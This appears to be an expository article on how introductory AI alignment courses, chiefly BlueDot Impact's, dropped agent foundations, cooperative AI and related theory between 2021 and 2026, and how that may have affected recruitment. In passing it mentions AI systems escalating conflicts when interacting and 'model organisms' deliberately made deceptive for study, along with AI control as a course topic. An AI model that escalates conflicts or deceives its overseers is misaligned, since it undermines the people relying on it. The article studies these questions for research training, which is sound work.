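# Alignment subfields that left introductory AI safety courses, and the effect on their recruitment

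## The five subfields and the courses that introduce newcomers to alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems that may be more capable than the people overseeing them. Many newcomers learn the subject from short online courses. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs the most widely used one. Between 2021 and 2026 that course dropped agent foundations, embedded agency and cooperative AI. Decision theory and suffering risks were only ever a marginal part of it. Did the omissions leave these five subfields with fewer new researchers?

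Dropping a subfield from introductory courses seems likely to reduce recruitment to it, since people rarely take up work they have not heard of. But low interest can also cause a subfield to be dropped, because a course designer with six weeks to fill will tend to cut whatever the fewest participants go on to use. In both cases, an outsider would see no week on embedded agency and few newcomers working on it. The rise of large language models could also have caused both changes, since it gave newcomers and course designers something new to study at about the same time and could have drawn each group away from theory independently.

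### What the subfields study

Agent foundations is theoretical research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents, goals and reasoning are. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The results are meant to apply to AI systems of any design. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote the founding research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They chose theory because nobody knew much about how advanced AI systems would work in detail. MIRI released the agenda, with six supporting papers, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014). It adopted the name "agent foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish this agenda from a second one.

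Logical uncertainty is one of the problems that Soares and Fallenstein list. Ordinary probability theory deals well with ignorance about facts, such as whether it will rain, but it assumes that the reasoner has already worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs. A machine that has not finished adding 6,288 and 1,048 violates that assumption, and the standard theory doesn't specify how confident it should be that the answer ends in a 6. The same problem arises in harder cases, such as when a machine has to guess what a long program will do before running it.

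Embedded agency is the part of agent foundations that studies agents made of the same stuff as the world they reason about and act in. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and her own decision is one of the facts about it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the best theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei. Their example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it could never be part of any world it considers.

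The five-and-ten problem shows how badly things can go for Emmy. An agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose the agent is a program that knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 earns more, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. If the program ever proved the sentence "taking the $5 earns $5, and taking the $10 earns $0", it would take the $5 and earn $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the program can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, says that a formal system able to prove "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true" can also prove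 the sentence. Given enough time to search, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, and because the search itself causes the error, searching longer does not fix it.

Decision theory is the study of which choices are rational. Alignment researchers care most about cases where other agents can predict or copy the chooser, which is common for computer programs. The classic puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box A holding $1,000 and an opaque box B holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take only B. The predictor has left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

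Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats her choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If she takes only box B, it is full with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, box B is full with probability 0.01, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. On this calculation, taking only box B has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

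Causal theorists object to this calculation because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. Let *p* be the probability that B is full. Taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*. If people who take one box tend to leave richer, causal theorists say, that is because the predictor rewards irrationality.

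Yudkowsky and Soares also favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but not on evidential grounds, because evidential reasoning goes wrong in other cases. If a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless, an evidential reasoner gives up smoking to avoid evidence that she has the lesion, and gains nothing. They propose that an agent ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best result. The predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, because she made it by modelling how the agent reasons, but the lesion does not. Their agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion case. They concede that nobody has a general method for working out which facts depend on a decision procedure in this way. The question is fairly concrete for AI, because two copies of one program, each told to maximise its own payoff and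 each reasoning causally, will betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both would do better by cooperating.

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems and people can avoid conflict and reach joint gains. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues named the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) and deliberately limited it to helping individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They identify four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions. A self-driving car in heavy traffic already faces the problem of commitment. Another car might let it cut across several lanes, but only if the self-driving car could promise not to stop in the gap.

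Bargaining is the standard test case. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes a seller who can get $1.00 elsewhere for a bag of rice and a buyer who can get one elsewhere for $2.00, so any price in between suits both. Current language models handle this kind of haggling well: across the five tested, between 97.5% and 100% of negotiations ended in a deal. In harder markets, more information can lead to worse results. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had three buyers and three sellers, all instances of the same model, trade in a single round of sealed prices. When the agents knew only how the buyers' valuations and the sellers' costs ranked, Grok 4.7 agents captured 97.4% of the available gains. When they knew everyone's exact figures, they captured 62.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% to 64.1%. Some agents used the extra information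 to hold out for better terms, and buyers and sellers who could have traded profitably set prices that did not meet. The effect varies by model and by market, and in a resource-trading game several models did better with full information.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, draws on political scientists' work on war for three explanations of why capable agents might miss a deal that both want: they cannot bind themselves to a settlement, they hold private information and have reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton thinks the third is the weakest. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. The expected value of war is 40 for the stronger country and 20 for the weaker. If they let a trusted simulator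 award the territory at the same odds, they avoid the losses of war, and the expected values rise to 60 and 40. The main obstacles are therefore commitment and private information, and aligning each system with its own owner removes neither.

AI systems can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Each model learned its own rules correctly, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is old, and the researchers expect better communication to solve many such cases.

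A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. It differs from extinction risk because humanity could die out with comparatively little suffering, or survive and spread into space along with a great deal of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Nobody would call that future an existential catastrophe, since it has ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, yet it would contain more than a quadrillion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today.

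Extortion is a typical problem in this subfield. A party that is indifferent to suffering can gain leverage over one that cares about it by threatening to cause it, so a more compassionate AI system makes a better target. Partly because of this, and partly because some humans have cruel intentions, DiGiovanni doubts in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that aligning AI with human intentions is enough to prevent such outcomes. DiGiovanni also grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, so their priority depends heavily on how much more one cares about preventing suffering than about creating happiness.

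The five subfields overlap. Decision theory is part of agent foundations, and Demski and Garrabrant list it as one of the four subproblems of embedded agency. Clifton's cooperative AI agenda, written at an organisation devoted to s-risks, includes a section on decision theory. A researcher who leaves one of these subfields may move to another, so anyone counting researchers has to decide where to place such people.

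### From first contact to a paid post

People in the field use "talent pipeline" to mean the steps by which a newcomer becomes a working researcher. Newcomers first encounter the field through a book, blog posts or a university group. They then take a course, which gives them an overview of the field and a set of peers. Next, they do their first supervised research in a project or fellowship. BlueDot runs a 30-hour project sprint with a mentor, and outside programmes such as MATS pair participants with established researchers. The last step is a paid job on an AI company's safety team or at a government institute or nonprofit.

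According to *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot Impact's page advertising its current alignment course, staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to fellowship leads and hiring managers, and give small grants to those who want to build something. A subfield dropped from the syllabus may therefore lose these introductions as well as readers. But even an excellent week on agent foundations would produce few researchers if no fellowship accepted its participants and nobody hired them, and the closure of MIRI's agent foundations team removed jobs in that subfield.

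Newcomers can also learn about alignment without a course. Before the course existed, beginners were usually advised to read everything on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish, and to talk to people in the field. The forum's material is still available. Its collection of curated sequences, *The Library*, lists *Embedded Agency* directly after *AGI safety from first principles*, an introduction by Richard Ngo, who helped write the first BlueDot syllabus. Anyone determined to find embedded agency could therefore still do so after the course left it out. But a course saves participants from having to sift through the material themselves, which probably matters most to people who do not yet know what they are looking for.

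### The BlueDot course

The course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England, that discussed technical papers on AI safety. Newcomers could not follow the discussions and did not come back, while the regulars grew tired of explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan, later a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, and Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, put together a curriculum to prepare people for the group. When the pandemic stopped in-person meetings, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people applied to the second round. The organisers called the course AGI Safety Fundamentals, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, later ran it as AI Alignment and now runs its successor, Technical AI Safety.

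The format has changed less than the name. In the early years participants gave five hours a week for eight weeks. They now give 30 hours, spread over either six weeks or six days. Each unit combines two to three hours of reading and writing with a two-hour video call, in which about eight participants discuss the material with an expert. The course is free. Its organisers put the completion rate at 75 to 80%, while large open online courses often have a rate of about 20%. The loss of ten hours, a quarter of the original course, has some bearing on the omissions because some material had to be cut.

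BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Elsewhere it gives a figure of over 5,000, alongside a much lower total for money raised, which suggests that count is older. Both figures cover all of its courses, including AI governance and biosecurity, so fewer people have studied alignment, perhaps far fewer.

BlueDot also calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". It depends on donors, so it has an interest in saying this, and it offers no comparison with other routes. The case against the omissions rests on this claim, because a course's reading list can shape the field more when a larger share of newcomers take that course. However, most early participants had read a book or a few blog posts on AI safety before they applied, and applicants now need to know the basics of how language models learn. That requirement favours people already drawn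 to empirical alignment research, which is done by experiment on current neural networks.

### Three explanations and the order of events

If the omissions cut recruitment, the number of newcomers should fall some time after the syllabus changes, because someone who takes the course this year may not hold a research post for another two or three years. The fall should be concentrated among people who came through the course, and recruitment from philosophy departments, mathematics and the forum should continue as before. A change in the syllabus could hardly affect decision theory and s-risks, so their intake should hold steady while that of agent foundations drops.

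If waning interest caused the omissions, then fewer people applied to work on a topic, fewer wrote about it, and participants rated that week of the course poorly before the designers removed it. We would expect the designers to give this reason when asked. Restoring the topic would achieve little, since the people it is supposed to attract had already lost interest.

A third factor may have changed both the syllabus and the intake of newcomers. The obvious candidates are the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone with an internet connection run experiments on a capable language model, and a shift in what funders were willing to pay for. If so, the syllabus and the intake would both have changed after the outside event, and intake would also have fallen in subfields the course never taught and among people who never took it.

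Dates alone are weak evidence for choosing between these accounts. A designer can rewrite a reading list in a week, whereas a doctoral student may need years to change subject, so a common cause would often produce the same order of events as an omission that cut recruitment. Both accounts can also be true. Designers might drop a topic because few people cared about it, and later participants would care even less because they had never heard of it. In that case newcomers' interest would fall before the syllabus changed, and the omission would still reduce it further.

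## What introductory syllabi taught, 2021 to 2026

BlueDot's alignment course lost its theoretical readings in stages. In 2021 and 2022, every participant had to read something on embedded agency. In early 2023, each discussion group could choose to spend a week on agent foundations. The next run, in March 2024, dropped that week and the one remaining reading on cooperative AI. The course had covered the five subfields very unequally from the start.

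### From required reading to optional week

The earliest record of the course is *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from the first 2021 syllabus. It is probably close to the original, since the group credits the Cambridge organisers with all of it and it matches what one participant in the first round remembered about the second week. Embedded agency comes in week 7, "Other paradigms for safety work". The required readings were "Embedded Agents", the first instalment of Demski and Garrabrant's series; a summary of the views of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability (research on what goes on inside neural networks); and half of a paper on open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new behaviour instead of settling on one solution. "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue that defends MIRI's kind of theory, was optional.

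Cooperative AI appeared more widely, but mostly in optional readings. These included *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an essay called "Multi-agent safety", and the preface and first two sections of Clifton's agenda. Week 4 had one related required reading, "What multipolar failure looks like", on catastrophes that grow out of coordination failures. There were no readings on decision theory or s-risks.

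One optional exercise on the central idea of embedded agency asked participants how a partially observable Markov decision process differs from the real world. In this standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the agent sees only part of its environment. But it stands outside that environment, and nothing there can alter how it thinks. Anyone who answered well had worked out for themselves the difference between Alexei, who is outside his environment, and Emmy, who is part of hers.

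Ngo revised the syllabus for the cohort that began in January 2022 and listed a reading time beside each item. "Other paradigms" dropped open-ended AI and now covered two approaches instead of three. Interpretability had 60 minutes of reading. MIRI's agenda had 55, with 30 for Soares's "MIRI's Approach", which defends the search for new mathematical frameworks, and 25 for "Embedded Agents". Clifton's first two sections, at 25 minutes, became required reading in the week on AI governance. The required readings for the seven weeks took a little over twelve hours, so MIRI's agenda made up about 7% of them, its largest share in any version that everybody followed.

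The two approaches parted company in the next version, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, which dates from 2022. Interpretability got a week of its own, with 95 minutes of required reading. Agent foundations shared the last week with governance and careers and kept 25 to 30 minutes, about 4% of the total. Participants read the first part of "Embedded Agents" and then picked one of three short pieces:

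- Logical induction is an idealised algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, which is the problem of logical uncertainty.
- Finite factored sets are a framework meant to replace the standard mathematics of causation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.
- Causal influence diagrams are a way of drawing an agent's situation so that one can read off which parts of it the agent has an incentive to influence.

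In the same week, Ngo's guide to careers in alignment took 30 minutes. Ngo made this cut during 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so the chatbot boom probably had little to do with it.

"MIRI's Approach" moved down to the further readings, where decision theory also appeared for the first time. "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and Ben Levinstein, was a ten-minute blog post on a decision theory that counts logical as well as physical causation. A harder paper by Andrew Critch considers two programs in a prisoner's dilemma that can read each other's source code, where each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch shows that they can reliably cooperate, although it might seem that each would wait for the other forever. The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for programs that have limited time, and the same theorem led to the program's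 mistake in the five-and-ten problem.

Ngo also told participants that agent foundations had weaker links to existing systems than the approaches in earlier weeks, and that researchers disagreed about its relevance to deep learning. In a follow-on curriculum for independent readers, Ngo cautioned against assuming a consensus about the usefulness of any research direction in alignment. In the introductory course, though, agent foundations was the only approach with a warning about its relevance.

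After the seven weeks of the 2022 course, participants spent at least ten hours on a project. Ngo suggested that anyone interested in agent foundations work through Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points, the mathematics behind many self-reference results. Half an hour of reading is rarely enough to make someone a researcher, but ten hours of exercises might show them whether they enjoy the work, so this suggestion may have mattered more for recruitment than the blog posts did.

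### The 2023 version

For some participants, agent foundations then got more space than it had ever had. BlueDot Impact's *Resources* for the agent foundations unit list seven assigned readings, which take an hour and 40 minutes. They include an explanation of AIXI by Hutter, "Embedded Agents", and readings on logical induction, causal influence diagrams and Clifton's agenda. Another is Yudkowsky on logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory. BlueDot wanted participants to be able to explain logical decision theory by the end of the unit. As far as the surviving syllabi show, this was the only time the course assigned a reading on decision theory. "Cheating Death in Damascus" remained optional.

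One of the seven readings, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, was about AI systems that cause damage while pursuing some other goal. BlueDot Impact explained its place in the unit with the example of a surgeon, whose operation hurts the patient but prevents worse suffering. A sensible measure of harm therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. BlueDot stretched the label "agent foundations" to cover causal reasoning and game theory as well as MIRI's agenda. It also warned that it had not yet confirmed more content for the week.

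Most of this reached only the groups that asked for it. Reynolds (2023), in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describes week 7 as a choice between governance, which was the default, and agent foundations. Reynolds, who had taken the course in 2021 and facilitated a group in this round, preferred governance, but the group chose agent foundations. The contents list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* (2023) shows the two as separate units, 7 and 8, with 94 minutes of governance reading. The separate units probably reflect how BlueDot later filed the material online. Read alone, the list wrongly suggests that every participant in 2023 spent a week on theory.

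In 2022 every participant read 50 to 55 minutes of theory, counting agent foundations and Clifton together. In 2023 groups that chose the alternative read about 100 minutes on the same subjects, and groups that kept the default read none. The average therefore rose only if at least half the groups chose agent foundations, and it is unclear how many did. People usually keep the default when they have no strong view, and newcomers to a field seldom have strong views about its branches, so the average probably fell, although Reynolds's group did choose agent foundations.

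As a side effect of the choice, groups that kept the default lost their reading on cooperative AI a year before everyone else did. Clifton's agenda had been required governance reading in the two earlier versions, but BlueDot moved it to the agent foundations week, and the default governance readings that Reynolds lists include no replacement.

The readings in the 2023 unit were also old. By the dates Reynolds gives, the seven ranged from 2016 to 2021, while the interpretability week in the same round included three works from 2022. Theory ages slowly, which could explain the older readings, and "Embedded Agents" is as good an introduction now as it was in 2018. But a course that wants to introduce newcomers to current research needs recent work that a beginner can follow, and BlueDot's agent foundations week included nothing recent.

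### The 2024 redesign

BlueDot Impact ran no alignment course between early 2023 and March 2024. BlueDot's *Template Session Plan* (2024), the facilitators' guide for the March round, lists seven learning sessions and four project sessions. The learning sessions cover the future of AI, the basic alignment problem, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), interpretability, technical governance and ways to contribute. Agent foundations is not among these topics, even as an alternative.

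The sessions still included some of the questions behind the missing subfields. In the second session, participants voted, on gut feeling, on whether transformative AI will resemble existing technology such as language models. Much of the case for agent foundations depends on the answer, since research meant for AI of any design is most valuable if the design changes. The sessions did not cover what someone who voted "no" should study instead. The first session had a role-play in which North Korea steals a powerful model and threatens to use it unless the United States helps expand North Korea's nuclear programme. Extortion is a central problem in work on s-risks and cooperative AI. The guide has participants improvise a response, with prompts about how the threat might develop and what might resolve it.

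For the next round, in June 2024, BlueDot lengthened the learning phase from seven sessions to eight. This was the clearest chance to bring theory back. BlueDot Impact (2024) reported that the new session covered three other topics: adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to trip them up), machine unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and AI control (keeping a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned). BlueDot said participants had expressed interest in the first two. It kept the same eight units in later rounds.

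BlueDot Impact did mention agent foundations that June, in two paragraphs on a page about areas the course "didn't touch on". In the first, it acknowledges that the course had stuck to fairly empirical work on today's neural networks, although nobody knows whether future systems will use similar technology, and that the field lacks even an agreed definition of alignment. In the second, it says that agent foundations "in some ways is the basic science of alignment". Cooperative AI gets three paragraphs, which mention that current AI systems seem to escalate conflicts when they interact. The page doesn't name decision theory or s-risks. By October it had hardly changed, apart from a few more pointers at the end, to a review article and to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this theory first appeared.

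By June 2024, that page's list of omitted topics also included imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying people, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out someone's goals by watching what they do. Imitation learning had been required reading in 2021 and 2022, and inverse reinforcement learning was still part of the course in 2023. Both are ordinary machine learning techniques with plenty of experiments behind them. The redesign therefore removed both theoretical and experimental work that had little to do with how companies were training language models, including agent foundations.

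Agent foundations lost more than those techniques did by being dropped from introductory courses. Engineers can learn inverse reinforcement learning from machine learning textbooks and university courses. Few of these cover embedded agency, so an alignment course was one of the likelier places for newcomers to learn about it.

BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* is still online, and its outline includes the agent foundations unit. A notice above the outline strongly recommends the new course to anyone not already partway through the old one.

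### Dropped from what?

The table compares the versions. "Core" means that the organisers assigned the reading to everyone, and "alternative" means that a group could choose it instead of another week. The times are the organisers' estimates. S-risks have no column because no version made them a topic.

| Version and name | Embedded agency | Other agent foundations | Decision theory | Cooperative AI |
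|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2021 syllabus, as adapted (AGI Safety Fundamentals) | Core, no time given | Further reading | Absent | Further reading |
| Late 2021 (AGI Safety Fundamentals) | Core, 25 min | Core, 30 min | Not core | Core, 25 min |
| 2022 (AGI Safety Fundamentals) | Core, 15 min | Core, 10–15 min | Further reading, 10 min | Core, 25 min |
| Early 2023 (AI Alignment) | Alternative | Alternative | Alternative | Alternative |
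| March 2024 (AI Alignment) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| June and October 2024 (AI Alignment) | Absent | Absent, but on the "not covered" page | Absent | Absent, but on the "not covered" page |
| 2026 (Technical AI Safety) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The alternative week of 2023 took about 100 minutes for all four columns together.

Embedded agency was required reading for two years, then an option for some groups, and was then dropped. The same is true of agent foundations in general, although it never had much time. Even at its peak as a requirement for everyone, it took up less than an hour of reading and part of one discussion.

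"Left" describes cooperative AI less well, because the paper that named the field was never required reading. Two versions of the course did require the opening of Clifton's agenda, but Ngo taught it under governance, as a way of seeing AI governance as the prevention of cooperation failures. This could have affected recruitment, since a participant who liked the reading would have come away thinking of policy work and might never have connected it with the technical research on negotiation and commitment that the field's founders had in mind.

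Introductory syllabi included very little decision theory even before they dropped it. They had one optional ten-minute post in 2022 and one reading in 2023, assigned only to groups that chose that week. These may have led a few people to the subject, but the loss of a single reading would probably not be visible in any count of researchers.

The Clifton reading is as close as the course came to s-risks, because Clifton wrote the agenda at the Center on Long-Term Risk. But in the 2022 exercise on it, participants had to explain why credible commitments matter in Clifton's game theory. No question in the exercise, or in Ngo's notes and discussion prompts for that week, was about suffering.

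### What took the time

Removing an optional week did not free any time for people who would not have chosen it. For most groups in March 2024, the governance week became a week on technical governance, and the two weeks on scalable oversight were reduced to one. Reinforcement learning from feedback, the main method for making chatbots behave well, got its own session.

Interpretability gained ground more clearly over the whole period. In late 2021 it had 60 minutes in a week shared with MIRI's agenda, which had 55. A year later it had 95 minutes, while MIRI's agenda had 25 to 30. In 2026 it has a unit of two hours and 35 minutes, and agent foundations has nothing. Both began under the heading "Other paradigms", as unusual approaches that might change how people do AI research, but only interpretability, which newcomers could practise on a real network, became a standard part of the curriculum.

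The rest of the current course is also practical. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* lists six units for Technical AI Safety, and the five after the first take about 14 hours of preparation. Training methods take three hours and 25 minutes. Evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, take two hours and 40 minutes. For one hour of that, participants study how a company of their choice (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) tests for safety. In 2023, participants could choose between governance and the theory of agents.

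Defences against harm take another two hours and 40 minutes. The final unit, in which participants choose a focus for their work and write a one-page plan, takes two hours and 50 minutes, more than the course ever gave to agent foundations. These figures include exercises, whereas the earlier ones count only reading, so the comparison somewhat overstates the length of the newer units. In the unit on training, "More safety techniques" lasts an hour and 25 minutes, of which only 25 minutes is required reading, according to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*. Its eight optional readings are all about ways of training or supervising neural networks, such as debate between models and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

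In the early versions, several subfields remained only in the optional readings. The 2022 list linked to material on decision theory. If the rest of the 2026 course resembles this unit, participants no longer come across such links by accident.

The alignment course also dropped its governance unit, but BlueDot runs separate courses for people interested in policy and strongly recommends that participants take its AGI Strategy course before the alignment course. On a smaller scale, cooperative AI also had its own course, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, which ran on the same online platform as the alignment course. BlueDot covered agent foundations only in the two paragraphs on the "not covered" page.

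### Other courses and textbooks

Other groups copy BlueDot's syllabus. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, ran a fellowship in autumn 2025 with readings it describes as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. Its eight weeks follow BlueDot's eight units, from an introduction to language models to contributing to AI safety, so they also leave out agent foundations. BlueDot encourages groups to reuse its curriculum. Its guidance for groups that want to run its courses independently includes a sample advertisement in which an imaginary college society tells students that it will follow BlueDot's curriculum (BlueDot Impact, 2026).

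*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), the syllabus of a reading fellowship, draws on an older version of Ngo's course. The readings and some of the sentences in its optional first week, on machine learning, come from that course. Ngo's 2022 syllabus ended with a week on agent foundations, governance and careers. The fellowship's last week still covers policy and careers, and includes Ngo's career guide, but model evaluations have replaced agent foundations. The organisers also added a week on AI control and another on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Agent foundations, decision theory and cooperative AI do not appear even among the further readings.

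The organisers seem to have decided for themselves to omit agent foundations, since they had a source that included it, whether or not they looked at BlueDot's later versions. This is some evidence for a common cause, because people other than BlueDot's staff were making the same cut at about the same time. But the organisers could also have been imitating BlueDot, since anyone who updated an alignment syllabus in 2025 would probably have glanced at BlueDot's current one.

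MAIA, an AI alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, seems to have chosen its own topics. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers eight weeks plus an introduction to machine learning. The summer outline starts with trends in AI capabilities, then covers misalignment, threat models, control, interpretability, governance and careers. None of the five subfields has a week or a listed topic. The closest topic, listed under threat models, is "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people might lose influence little by little as AI systems take over economic and political functions.

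The organisers clearly revise the outline often. In spring, MAIA's description of the week on interpretability and evaluations listed tests of a model's capabilities and tendencies, and auditing for misalignment. By summer the list included natural language autoencoders, which put a network's internal activity into words, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it. A syllabus that changes this much within a few months will favour subfields that regularly produce new results about current models. MAIA also assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, so participants have no list of further readings to take home.

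University courses for credit are harder to classify, since many describe an emphasis more than a reading list. Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) announced one that would concentrate on measurement and scale. It argues that AI researchers can usually improve on an objective once they can measure it, and that measurement is harder for safety, partly because failures can come from interactions between many components, human and artificial. Such a course could easily include multi-agent problems, but agent foundations would fit less well because its open problems are mostly about finding the right definitions, and there is little to measure until researchers find them. The emphasis is striking because the blog is written by theoretical computer scientists, who might have been natural allies of agent foundations.

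Two textbooks, which have more room than eight-week courses, kept part of what the courses cut. The ninth chapter of *AISF Alignment Express*, an introductory textbook on AI safety, covers agent foundations. A student group that wanted a week on the subject used that chapter, according to its notes, *Agent foundations*. The members read and discussed it for about half an hour, then listened to a talk by Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard. They found the book more structured than the AI Safety Fundamentals course. They spent about as much time on the chapter as Ngo had given the subject in 2022.

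The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes a textbook with the opposite selection of topics. One of its eight chapters covers collective action problems, in which choices that make sense for each party leave all of them worse off. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example, and much of cooperative AI starts from it. Another chapter covers complex systems, and an appendix covers normative ethics. The chapter on the safety of single systems includes monitoring, robustness, alignment and related topics. The book has no chapter on agent foundations, and lack of space is unlikely to be the whole reason, since it covers philosophy and game theory.

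## Why course designers left the topics out

BlueDot seems never to have published a reason for dropping agent foundations or cooperative AI. Its staff, chiefly Adam Jones, who developed the curriculum, wrote two long reviews of the 2024 alignment course, a summary of interviews with participants and a proposal for restructuring the course. They explained even much smaller decisions, such as scrapping an introductory week on machine learning. Readers have to infer the reason for the omissions, mostly from what the designers wrote about the topics they kept or added.

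BlueDot Impact came closest to explaining its omissions on a page about areas its course did not cover. It said that an eight-week, part-time course cannot cover everything in a fast-moving field, that the course was mostly empirical, and that most of the research covered was about making individual AI systems safer. Those remarks put agent foundations and cooperative AI outside the course's emphasis, but they do not explain how BlueDot chose that emphasis. A preference for experiments does not account for every omission either. BlueDot also left out research on "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive in order to study them, and this research is as experimental as most of what BlueDot kept.

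Ngo had expressed a more specific doubt in the 2022 syllabus, warning about the relevance of agent foundations to deep learning. But Ngo still required the reading, and asked groups to discuss when scientists had found a mathematical formalism that let them understand something that had confused them, and how optimistic those cases should make anyone about agent foundations. The doubt may have become a reason to omit the topic once other people took over the curriculum, but none of them seems to have said so.

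### Limited weeks

By September 2024 the course ran for thirteen weeks, but only four were for core content. According to BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI safety courses proposal*, introductions and basic material on AI took four weeks and projects took five. Adding weeks risked losing participants. Other groups that ran BlueDot's courses had found that fewer people signed up for one long course than for two shorter ones, and long courses gave participants more time to drop out. In June 2024, after BlueDot added a session, 67% of participants attended the last learning session, down from 71% in March. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, thought the extra week had probably caused the drop.

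To add a week on theory, the course would therefore have had to drop another topic or lose some participants, so shortage of time is a plausible reason for leaving it out. But in June BlueDot Impact had a spare week. It wrote that it wanted eight sessions to match its other courses, that AI control fit poorly in the governance week, and that adversarial robustness and machine unlearning were "actively pursued research agendas" missing from the course. Agent foundations and cooperative AI were also missing research agendas. As far as BlueDot reported, the difference was that participants had asked about robustness and unlearning.

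Jones later explained fairly clearly when a topic is worth cutting. Participants saw AI control as the less relevant part of the new session, and Jones considered dropping it, though it stayed in the course. Jones's reasons were that later sessions did not build on it, good resources were scarce and people could easily pick it up later. Nothing later in the course had built on agent foundations either, and the 2023 readings on it were old. But most people would find logical induction and Löb's theorem hard to pick up later, which is a reason to teach them in a group with an expert present.

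Staff time may have mattered more than participants' time. The optional week of 2023 took no time from the groups that chose governance, but somebody still had to find its readings, write its exercises and keep both up to date. BlueDot had a team of five in mid-2024 and described this kind of upkeep as a lot of work. An optional week would have needed about as much upkeep as a required one.

### Ratings and difficulty

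Participants liked the version without theory. Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the core readings in March 2024 averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings. About 74% of participants came to the last learning session, compared with an estimated 44% in early 2023. BlueDot cited the excellent feedback as a reason not to make other large changes in June.

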